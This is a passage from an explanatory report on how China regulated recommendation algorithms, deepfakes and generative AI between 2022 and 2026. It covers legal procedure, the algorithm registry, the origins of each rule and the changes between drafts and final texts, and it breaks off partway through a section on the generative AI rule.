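# Successive Rules on Recommendation Algorithms, Deepfakes and Generative AI: How Fast They Came and Whether They Kept Pace

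## What does it mean to regulate AI by successive rules, and what would keeping pace mean?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can write a single statute for the whole technology, or they can issue a narrow binding rule for one application and add another when a different application starts to cause trouble. China has followed the second approach longest. Between 2022 and 2026 its regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), brought into force separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services, labels for AI-made content and AI companions. The country still had no general AI statute on 4 November 2026, the business news outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although officials had just promised to speed up work on one.

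Supporters of regulating AI by successive rules argue that it lets law keep up with a fast-moving technology. Some critics reply that law should not try to keep up. Both sides tend to leave "keeping up" undefined, which matters because a rule can arrive early and still fail to achieve its purpose.

### Three technologies, three kinds of trouble

A recommendation algorithm picks and orders things that already exist, usually based on data about what a user has clicked, watched or bought. The feed in a video app is the familiar case, but the Chinese rule on these algorithms also covers software that sets expected waiting times for food deliveries, according to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The harm comes from the pattern of choices, so a feed may distort what millions of people see even if every item in it is true and lawful.

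A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of a person that was made or altered with AI. Each one can do harm on its own, because someone believes it or because it depicts someone who did not consent. A label or consent requirement addresses these harms fairly directly. Chinese law uses the wider term "deep synthesis", which covers any use of deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes.

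A generative model produces new material on request, and the same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) treats this generality as the new difficulty, because the risks can surface in any setting where people use the model. Labels that mark content as AI-generated help less here, since someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose already knows that a machine wrote the answer and needs to know whether it is right.

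The legal categories overlap more than these descriptions suggest. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists five kinds of algorithm under the 2022 recommendation rule: personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, scheduling systems and, less predictably, algorithms that generate or synthesise content. A company that runs one chatbot can therefore have duties under several rules at once.

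### One broad statute or a run of narrow rules

Sheehan calls a rule "vertical" if it targets one application and "horizontal" if it tries to cover all uses of a technology, as the European Union's AI Act does. No real rule is purely one or the other. He also calls the Chinese approach "iterative": when regulators find a rule flawed or too narrow, they release another to correct or expand it.

One argument for regulating rule by rule is that regulators can learn from each rule. Sheehan's main example is the algorithm registry, a government database where companies submit details of their algorithms. The 2022 recommendation rule created it, and later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI reused it, so the CAC did not have to invent a disclosure system each time. CAC officials also learned on the job, having reportedly understood little of the technical detail in early meetings with companies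 about their submissions.

The method also has drawbacks. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm inside it, and Sheehan reports that regulators accept such confusion as a consequence of governing something that changes quickly. A more serious weakness is that narrow rules depend on regulators being able to tell one application from another. That was easy with a news feed and a face-swapping app, but it gets much harder as models become more general and a single model can tutor, provide companionship and write code.

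### The ranks of Chinese legal instruments

How fast a Chinese rule can appear depends a good deal on its legal rank, because rank decides who has to approve it.

| Instrument | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, by majority vote; the President signs | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council (the cabinet), after Ministry of Justice review; the Premier signs | 2025 provisions on tax information from internet platforms |
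| Departmental rule | A meeting of the issuing ministry or regulator; its head signs | The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms |
| Technical standard | The Standardisation Administration of China | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI content |

China's laws are slow to pass by design. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Standing Committee, the smaller body that does most of the legislature's work, normally deliberates a bill at three separate meetings before a vote. If members disagree widely about whether the law is necessary or workable, the bill can wait two years, after which the leadership may drop it. But a narrow bill on which the parties largely agree can pass at one meeting.

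State Council regulations do not go through the legislature, but they still face a queue. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) describes four steps: a project wins a place on the annual legislative plan, an agency drafts the text, the Ministry of Justice reviews and often rewrites it, and the State Council decides whether to adopt it.

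A departmental rule needs no legislative vote and no signature from the Premier. The ministry that wants the rule drafts and adopts it. Public comment takes little time. The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) reports a minimum of 30 days "in general", with the exceptions left unexplained. Foreign businesses had asked for 60 to 90 days. Overlapping powers can slow the process. Under the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), ministries whose powers overlap must issue a rule jointly, and a rule that one of them issues alone is void. This is one reason several agencies sign most of the CAC's AI rules.

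The ministries can act this quickly, but their powers are weaker. A departmental rule may only implement higher law and cannot add obligations that have no basis in it. The AI rules therefore rely on general statutes about cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that gives later rules a firmer legal basis. Because names also reflect legal rank, ministries may call their rules "provisions" or "measures" but never "regulations", a distinction that English-language accounts often miss. "Interim measures" are binding departmental rules that the issuer labels provisional, but the label sets no end date. The Legislation Law sets a two-year limit on stopgap rules by local governments, but not on rules by ministries.

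Technical standards contain the tests and thresholds. GB standards are mandatory, while GB/T standards are only recommendations, though regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied. The Standardisation Administration issued 27 AI-related standards in 2025.

The record partly fits this account of speed. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law. Legal 500's 2026 overview still reported no official draft, though by then ministries had finished rules on generative services, labels and AI companions. Procedure cannot be the whole explanation, since the legislature was also in no hurry. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) describes lawmakers who wanted more consensus first and an industry that pressed them to put development ahead of regulation.

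### "Small, fast, flexible"

Chinese officials call their preference for narrow, quick measures *xiao kuai ling* (小快灵), "small, fast, flexible". A "small" measure addresses only one problem. Wang Hongyu, a senior official at the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, recommended the approach for AI in 2024 and contrasted it with the EU's comprehensive act, MLex reported. The CAC's legal bureau made the same case in June 2026 when it explained the new rule on AI companions, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026).

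The idea extends beyond AI. *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (冀, 2026) reports that the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, praised it at a press conference in May 2026, and that his examples included rules on supplying cruise ships in port. Wu also promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation at the same event, so officials do not treat the approach as a substitute for general law. Since 1 July 2026 the State Council has also had a faster procedure for its own regulations, but only for measures that are urgent, limited in scope and free of significant dispute, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). AI measures may not qualify if they are as contested as the CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI, which set off a lively public argument among scholars and companies.

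A related phrase, "trigger-based regulation", appears in China's current five-year plan. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan explains it as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly once concrete risks emerge. Zhang likewise counts it as a strength that China's rules address observable risks rather than hypothetical ones. Some delay is deliberate under this approach, and any judgment of the rules' speed has to take that into account. The approach is sensible for harms that start small and that a later rule can undo, but poor for harms that arrive all at once.

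### The pacing problem, and the case for leaving the law alone

Concern about keeping pace rests on the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than the law can follow. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape while its consequences are still unknown and hard to control once people depend on it. Faster rulemaking shortens the wait between seeing a harm and acting on it, but it does not help regulators identify harms that nobody has seen yet.

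One response is to write new law in general terms. "Technology-neutral" laws regulate uses and effects and avoid naming techniques that may soon be obsolete, and EU institutions have made this a principle of good drafting. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers rarely need new law at all, because courts can extend existing general principles of tort, contract, due process and criminal law case by case. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. Dickinson traces a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and cites more than 150 federal AI bills in a single US Congress as its latest turn.

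He thinks technology-specific rules go wrong for three main reasons. Legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good detailed rules would need. Large firms tend to shape such rules because they have the most to gain from doing so. Rules also become outdated because the procedure for updating them is so burdensome that agencies stop trying.

Chinese court decisions offer some support for his view. Legal 500 describes a case in which the Beijing Internet Court found that an AI companion app had violated a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. The same court treated the facial data in face-swapping apps as personal information under the existing privacy statute. Neither result depended on an AI-specific rule. Wang, too, suggested leaving some AI questions to existing law and judicial interpretation.

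The argument is weaker where no identifiable person can sue. Nobody has an obvious legal claim over a feed that narrows what a whole population reads, and no court judgment in a private dispute will produce a common format for hidden labels that every platform's software can detect. Ossification is a complaint about American rulemaking, which involves heavy procedure and frequent litigation, whereas a Chinese ministry can replace its own rule fairly easily. The objection about knowledge applies best to China, because a ministry that can make rules within months can also base them on a bad guess.

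### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

*Timing* has two measures. The response lag runs from a technology's wide public use to the day the first binding rule on it takes effect. The drafting time runs from a published draft to the day that rule takes effect. A government that ignores a technology for five years and then writes a rule in six months has a short drafting time but a long response lag. Liu points out that public statements and early consultations do not end a lag, because they change nobody's obligations. The response lag counts only rules aimed at the technology, so a country that relies on general law will look slow even if its courts were ready from the start.

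*Coverage* means that a rule applies to what the technology now does and sets useful duties for those uses. China finalised its deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule's text covered most generative AI, but the CAC judged it insufficient because its drafters had designed its duties with deepfakes in mind.

*Effect* means whether the rule changed behaviour. It is the hardest of the three to measure and probably the most important. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European AI experts over two rounds in 2024. The panel agreed that whether AI regulation lasts will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. This is the opinion of a panel with almost nobody from industry, but it conflicts with the EU's confidence in technology-neutral drafting.

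A rule can arrive quickly and show high compliance yet cover few cases and change nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose that phone apps which clone a voice from a short recording come into wide use in January. A regulator publishes a draft rule in April, and it takes effect in October. The response lag is nine months and the drafting time six, which would be quick almost anywhere. The rule requires any app that stores a voice recording to open each call with a spoken notice. By October, however, most callers have switched to tools that run on their own computers and store nothing, so the rule covers only 200 of every 1,000 cloned calls. Of those 200, 150 open with the notice, and the regulator can truthfully announce 75 per cent compliance. But the rule did not raise that share, which was the same in September because the big app makers had already adopted the notice for their own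 reasons.

### Amending, replacing and adding

A regulator can amend a rule, replace it or add another. An amended rule stays in force with new wording. A replaced rule lapses, and companies have a single new text to follow. When a regulator adds a rule, the old one stands and companies must satisfy both. China has mostly added rules. This is quick, since nobody has to reopen an old compromise, but as rules accumulate, they become more likely to conflict.

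The Legislation Law sets out how to resolve such conflicts. Departmental rules rank equally with one another. When two provisions from the same authority conflict, the newer takes precedence over the older and the specific over the general. If a newer general provision contradicts an older specific one, the body that issued both decides which applies. Companies subject to overlapping AI rules may therefore have to ask the regulators who wrote them.

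Each new draft, whether it amends, replaces or adds to existing rules, has its own drafting time, but each technology has only one response lag, which ends with the first binding rule. A regulator that softens a draft before it takes effect has not amended, replaced or added a rule, however much the text has changed. A regulator can also change what companies must do without changing the rule, by having the technical standard beneath it rewritten.

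## How did China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes come about?

China's first two AI rules were the rule on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, and the rule on deep synthesis, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Their origins go back to a 2016 dispute over a news app. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) followed each term and duty in the finished texts back through state newspapers, committee papers and conversations with people who had advised the drafters.

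Sheehan describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a real-world development creates demand for action. Communist Party ideology and the priorities of its leader, Xi Jinping, then shape how officials understand the problem. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over remedies, and finally the ministries write a text. In practice, ideas move both up and down the funnel. Xi does not appear to have written any of the AI rules, and Sheehan gives most of the credit to mid-level officials and the outsiders around them. Most of the drafting took place in private, so his account is more reliable on public events than on who persuaded whom.

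### A news app without an editor

ByteDance created the news app Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. The app uses an algorithm to give each reader a personal stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched readers with what interested them and had no business teaching them values. He also rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief.

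The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied on 23 December with an editorial that did not name Toutiao. It argued that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three articles on consecutive days, blaming recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and infringing copyright.

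Some of these complaints were fair. In 2016 a student died after medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and dubious medical advertising later appeared on Toutiao. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. Even so, Sheehan thinks control of the news mattered most. The party had always been able to find the person who chose to feature a story, but on Toutiao an algorithm chose stories based on the reader's interests rather than the party's.

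Officials first dealt with ByteDance directly. In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app made a "New Era Channel", named after one of Xi's slogans, its default in place of the social news feed. In January 2018 ByteDance tried to calm things by having a senior engineer publicly explain how the algorithm worked, but this did little to help. In April the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned the company again. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised. The penalties disciplined ByteDance but left other companies to guess what their own algorithms should do.

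### Face swaps and two hurried rules

Concern about deepfakes in China began in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" used AI to replace an actress's face with that of another, Yang Mi, in a scene from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread immediately, and within two days he had deleted it and apologised. In April a subcommittee of the legislature, which was then revising the civil code, announced a ban on using technological fabrication to violate people's rights in their own likeness. It said that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face-swapping.

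In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days, and complaints about privacy and misinformation followed. By November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator had issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned using deep learning to make or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan says the rule was probably a "slapdash response" to Zao, since it did not make clear which apps it covered or what counted as a proper label.

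The CAC followed with a broader rule in December 2019 on what it called the online information content ecosystem. The rule sorted online material into content to encourage, discourage or ban. Platforms had to adjust their recommendation systems to match, and to intervene manually so that lists of hot topics showed politically desirable items. They also had to respect users' right to make selections, although the CAC did not explain in the rule what that meant in practice.

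The two stopgap rules already contained much of what came later, including labels, the fake news ban and manual control of trending lists. But they lacked detail, and neither was mainly about recommendation algorithms.

### From committee to draft

While it issued these stopgaps, the CAC was gathering knowledge. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state-owned firms that a government think tank in effect leads, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and respect users' choices. It wrote technical requirements for recommending news, and by 2020 companies could apply for a certificate based on them. It also asked companies to submit descriptions of software that made or detected deepfakes. The certificate did not give full legal protection,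 but it showed companies roughly where regulation was heading.

Covid-19 slowed the work in early 2020. That December, the party's Central Committee issued an outline for legal development up to 2025 that called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, among many other tasks. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both topics into the outline. The CAC had already made itself the regulator for them, and it now had a mandate from the top of the party to write proper rules.

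The CAC knows a great deal about controlling online content but has less expertise of its own in machine learning and the law around it, so it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule and ask some of them to draft passages. A bureau within the CAC then circulates the text to the other bureaus, followed by other ministries. Next, the CAC publishes a draft for comment. The ministries see the revised version before the final text appears.

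The CAC's explanatory note on its deep synthesis draft, which accompanies the Chinese text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), fits this account. It describes visits to companies, research institutes and universities, followed by seminars with technical and legal experts. According to the note, the CAC wanted another rule because companies still needed to know which uses were covered and what each party had to do, even though three earlier documents, including the recommendation rule and the November 2019 rule, touched on synthetic content.

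| | Recommendation rule | Deep synthesis rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, by the CAC alone | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Final text signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Signatories | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator | CAC, industry ministry, public security ministry |

The ministries signed the recommendation rule about four months after the CAC published its draft, and the rule took effect about six months after the draft. They signed the deep synthesis rule about ten months after its draft was published, and it took effect a little over eleven months after the draft.

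### Riders, rivals and a change of name

The ministries that joined at the end brought their own concerns. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, was in the middle of a campaign against large internet platforms when it co-signed the recommendation rule. The final text has a separate article against using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition, which Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for. But the August draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), already listed improper competition and favouring one's own products among the forbidden uses of an algorithm. The ministries also removed the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that a platform attaches to people to predict their tastes.

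The protections for workers grew out of concerns about food delivery. By 2020 about six million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 per cent of the business. Their algorithms assigned orders and set delivery times and riders' pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long report on riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet those times, and on some who died. It drew heavily on the work of Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders.

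The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden to customers. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies told them to set delivery times with a moderate algorithm instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC's draft included a duty towards workers.

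Here the evidence for outside influence is direct, because advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the provision. But the riders themselves had no part in making the rule, and those who organised fared badly. Police often detained strike leaders, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent organiser.

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, also influenced the deepfake rule. It had a lot to gain from AI-made media because it owns a streaming business, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all AI-generated content as deepfakes. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name, described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and warned governments against acting in haste. The phrase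 "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report, but by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft.

Nobody outside the process knows how the term got into the rule. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked up a phrase already in use. It is also unclear whether Tencent gained much. Officials had worried mainly about swapped faces, but the report covered many kinds of AI-generated media, and the rule's definition is just as broad, including text and image enhancement as well as faces. Sheehan acknowledges that regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. If the report did widen the rule, Tencent got a milder name for its products, but the rule also covered more of them.

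### What the recommendation rule requires

The rule applies to companies that use algorithms to provide information to users in mainland China, and it does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". The CAC's official explanation described a threat to "ideological security, social fairness, and the lawful rights and interests of internet users", as quoted in a commentary that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in translation. The rule's duties address these concerns in roughly that order.

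Article 6 of the final text (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022) requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for material in line with party values. Article 11 requires platforms to have a way for staff to intervene by hand, and to display approved material prominently on front pages and in trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. This restores something like the editor that Zhang had said Toutiao did not need. Another article forbids platforms from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion, so the manual control has to serve the state's priorities rather than the company's.

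Under Article 17, a provider must offer either a version that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the provider must stop them immediately. Users can also choose or delete the tags that the platform uses to profile them. When an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation. The draft went further, letting users demand both an explanation and a remedy whenever they believed an algorithm had such an effect.

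*Prices.* Article 21 bars providers from using consumers' preferences or buying habits to treat them "unreasonably" differently in price or other terms. For example, an app could not charge a regular customer more for the same hotel room because past purchases suggest they will not shop around. The rule does not define "unreasonable", so ordinary discounts for new customers are presumably still lawful.

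Article 20 requires platforms that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working hours and decide rewards. The draft contained a similar duty but mentioned workers' rights only in general terms. The article sets no maximum number of orders and no minimum delivery time, so companies decide what counts as an improvement.

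Penalties vary by article. For breaches of some articles, including those on registering algorithms and switching them off, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about 15,000 US dollars). The draft's ceiling was 30,000 yuan. The articles on approved content, prices and workers have no penalty of their own, so regulators must rely on other laws and rules. This is a weakness for workers and shoppers, because a company may have a clear duty to them but face a penalty only if another law or rule covers the breach.

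Some of the practical detail came from an industry association, the Internet Society of China, which issued its *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025) more than three years after the rule took effect.

### How the algorithm registry works

The rule's most lasting innovation was the algorithm registry. China has long required people to file records with the state on things such as construction projects and the colour of a car. It later extended this requirement to websites, and in 2019 the CAC set up a registry for blockchain services. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after the student's death exposed how little people knew about Baidu's search results. New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use may also have been a model, since one expert pointed to it during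 the CAC's consultations. Unlike that directory, which helps citizens oversee their government, the Chinese registry mainly helps the government oversee companies.

A filing goes through these steps:

1. The company decides whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rule does not define either phrase. In practice the duty reaches all public-facing AI services, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*.
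2. Within ten working days of launching the service, the company files online. It gives its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication.
3. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the summary. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives the reason.
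4. The company displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published summary.
5. If the filed details change, the company updates them within ten working days. If it ends the service, it cancels the filing within twenty.

The online forms require more information than the rule mentions. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies must give the name and source of every dataset they used to train the model, whether open-source or built in-house, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that regulators would get access to the code itself, as some observers had assumed.

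Pi and colleagues show that the self-assessment template varies with the type of algorithm. Providers of news feeds must describe how they keep content diverse. Providers of dispatch systems must explain how they evaluate the systems' decisions, and providers of generative services must cover the security of their models and data. All providers must explain how they reduce risks and protect users' rights. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can verify submissions this detailed.

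The public sees very little of this. The CAC released its first batch of 30 filings in August 2022, ranging from search filters to an app that recommends parenting tips. The entry for "hot search", the trending list on the social network Weibo, describes a score that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du say an outsider could more or less have guessed this. Regulators withhold the rest over concerns about trade secrets. The CAC publishes each batch as a Word document, with no search page, so anyone studying the registry has to compile it by hand.

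Under the 2022 rule, a company files its recommendation algorithm *after* launch, and the regulator checks only whether the papers are complete. The text therefore does not support Pi and colleagues' description of the registry as a condition of entering the market, at least for recommendation algorithms. Bit Wise, writing under a pseudonym for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reaches the same view of the original design in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers. The lawyers described the ordinary filing as largely a formality. Regulators later built a separate, tougher process for large generative models.

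The rule also requires the same companies to carry out a security assessment under other state rules, which it does not name. Sheehan thinks the likely model for the self-assessment report is a 2018 CAC document on online services that can influence public opinion.

### What the deep synthesis rule requires

AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English version of the final rule, defines deep synthesis to include question-and-answer dialogue, music, face swapping and 3D reconstruction. The rule's duties are easiest to understand by applying them to one product, such as an imaginary app that puts a user's friends into scenes from famous films.

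The app must verify a user's real identity, for example through a phone number or identity card, before the user can publish anything with it. When the user uploads a friend's photograph, the app must prompt the user to tell the friend and get the friend's separate consent. The rule does not require the company to check whether the friend agreed, so a dishonest user can ignore the prompt.

The app's developer must review both users' inputs and the system's outputs, either automatically or with human staff. It keeps a database of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content. If it finds any, it must keep records, report to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. The rule covers much more than deepfakes of private people. It also bars fake news and content that harms "the image of the nation", which makes the developer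 responsible for policing political speech as well as fraud.

Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything that users generate or edit, and the mark must not interfere with using the content. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the result might confuse or mislead the public. The services it lists include chatbots that imitate people, voice cloning, face swapping and realistic virtual scenes. For other services, the company only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Nobody may remove or hide either kind of mark.

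These labelling duties changed a good deal between draft and final text. The January 2022 draft required visible labels on all the listed services, whether or not they might mislead anyone, and specified where some labels should go, such as a spoken notice in an audio clip. The final rule requires only that labels be in "a reasonable position". It also dropped the draft's requirement that providers stop spreading unlabelled content as soon as they found it, and added a ban on removing labels. A technical standard added some detail in 2023, but China did not have a full rule on labels until 2025.

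The app also needs a security assessment because it edits faces. So do tools that generate or edit voices, and tools for objects or scenes that might affect national security, the national image or the public interest. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body. It needs a further assessment when it launches a new product or function that could influence public opinion. The rule does not specify what either assessment must cover.

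### What the second rule took from the first

The CAC published its deep synthesis draft four weeks after it signed the recommendation rule, and more than a month before that rule took effect. The draft would have required companies to file under the recommendation rule's procedure, even though the registry had not yet opened. It also reused several of that rule's other duties, usually with a wider reach.

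| Device | Recommendation rule | Deep synthesis rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filing in the registry | Services that can influence public opinion (Article 24) | The same procedure, now also for technical suppliers (Article 19) |
| Security assessment | The same services (Article 27) | Their new products and functions (Article 20), and tools that edit faces or voices (Article 15) |
| Database for spotting unlawful content | Platforms check what they distribute (Article 9) | Providers also check what users type or upload (Article 10) |
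| Labels on synthetic content | Platforms label unmarked items before passing them on (Article 9) | Providers mark content when they generate it (Articles 16 and 17) |
| Ban on fake news | Recommendation services (Article 13) | Providers and users (Article 6) |

The labels and the fake news ban go back even further, to the hurried rule of November 2019. The second rule left out the recommendation rule's rights to switch off recommendations and to get an explanation, perhaps because people choose to use a generator but often have a feed chosen for them. It also has no fine of its own. The draft set one of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but under the final text regulators apply the penalties in other laws, with heavier ones where the consequences are serious.

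The biggest change from the draft was to the registry. The draft had counted companies that supply the underlying technology as service providers, but the final rule put them in a separate category, "technical supporters", and required them to file as well. In the translation held by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights laws, Article 19 applies the recommendation rule's filing procedure to both groups. One model can therefore appear in the registry twice. Bit Wise reports that Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its public app and again as a technical supporter for its business customers.

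Article 13 of the second rule also requires app stores to check a deep synthesis app's security assessment and filing, and to act against apps that break the rules, including by refusing to list them. Some stores now demand a filing number before they list a new app, according to Pi and colleagues. So even without the CAC amending the recommendation rule, a company that is formally allowed to file up to ten working days after launch may need its number before it can reach most customers.

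Pi and colleagues found that by November 2025 the registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Generative services made up 67.3 per cent of the entries, and technical support for them another 20 per cent. That left only about one entry in eight for the feeds, rankings, search tools and dispatch systems that the CAC had built the registry to record.

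## How did China's generative AI rule change from draft to enforceable standard?

ChatGPT had been available abroad for six weeks when the deep synthesis rule took effect on 10 January 2023. The rule covered generated text, so a Chinese company launching a similar chatbot had to follow it. By February, Chinese authorities had also told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to connect ChatGPT to their platforms. Even so, on 11 April the CAC published a draft rule specifically for generative AI.

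### What the deep synthesis rule missed

The deep synthesis rule's labels, designed for deepfakes, could not correct a chatbot's false answer or stop a politically unwelcome one. Sheehan also points out that the rule covered only services provided over the internet, which left out models that ran offline.

The new draft put more emphasis on text and on training data, the material a model learns from. A platform can delete an offending post, but a model writes a new answer each time, so a regulator who wants to control the answers has reason to look at the training data.

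Sheehan notes that the draft covered almost exactly the same applications as the deep synthesis rule. That rule stayed in force, and Article 12 of the generative AI rule requires providers to follow the earlier rule's labelling requirements.

### Four months from draft to force

The comment period closed on 10 May 2023, Sun and Zeng write in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An internal CAC meeting approved the measures 13 days later, on 23 May, according to the official order. Six other bodies then agreed to them: the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. Their heads signed the order on 10 July, the CAC published it on 13 July and it took effect on 15 August, a little over four months after the draft.

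Thirteen days is a short time to weigh comments on a contested text. The drafters may have made further changes while the other ministries considered it, but the order gives only the dates.

The final version added the word "interim" to the title and expanded the text from 21 articles to 24. In the table below, the draft follows the translation in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the final text follows a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Zhong Lun.

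| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative products, and services to the public (Article 2) | Services to the public in mainland China only (Article 2) |
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
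| After a bad output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to regulators (Article 14) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning, public criticism or correction order; in serious cases, suspension or termination plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Warning, public criticism or correction order; in serious cases, suspension (Article 21) |
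| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service to the public, before launch (Article 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; no timing given (Article 17) |
| Users' identity | Provider must collect it (Article 9) | Provider must sign a service agreement with registered users (Article 9) |
| Excessive reliance | Provider must guard against it for all users (Article 10) | Provider must guard against it for minors (Article 10) |

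### From guarantees to efforts

Large language models generate answers from statistical patterns in text, and they sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which engineers call hallucination. Nobody knew how to eliminate hallucination in 2023, so companies could not have met the draft's requirement that output be true and accurate. The requirement for training data was about as hard to meet, because developers collect text from millions of websites and cannot check it all.

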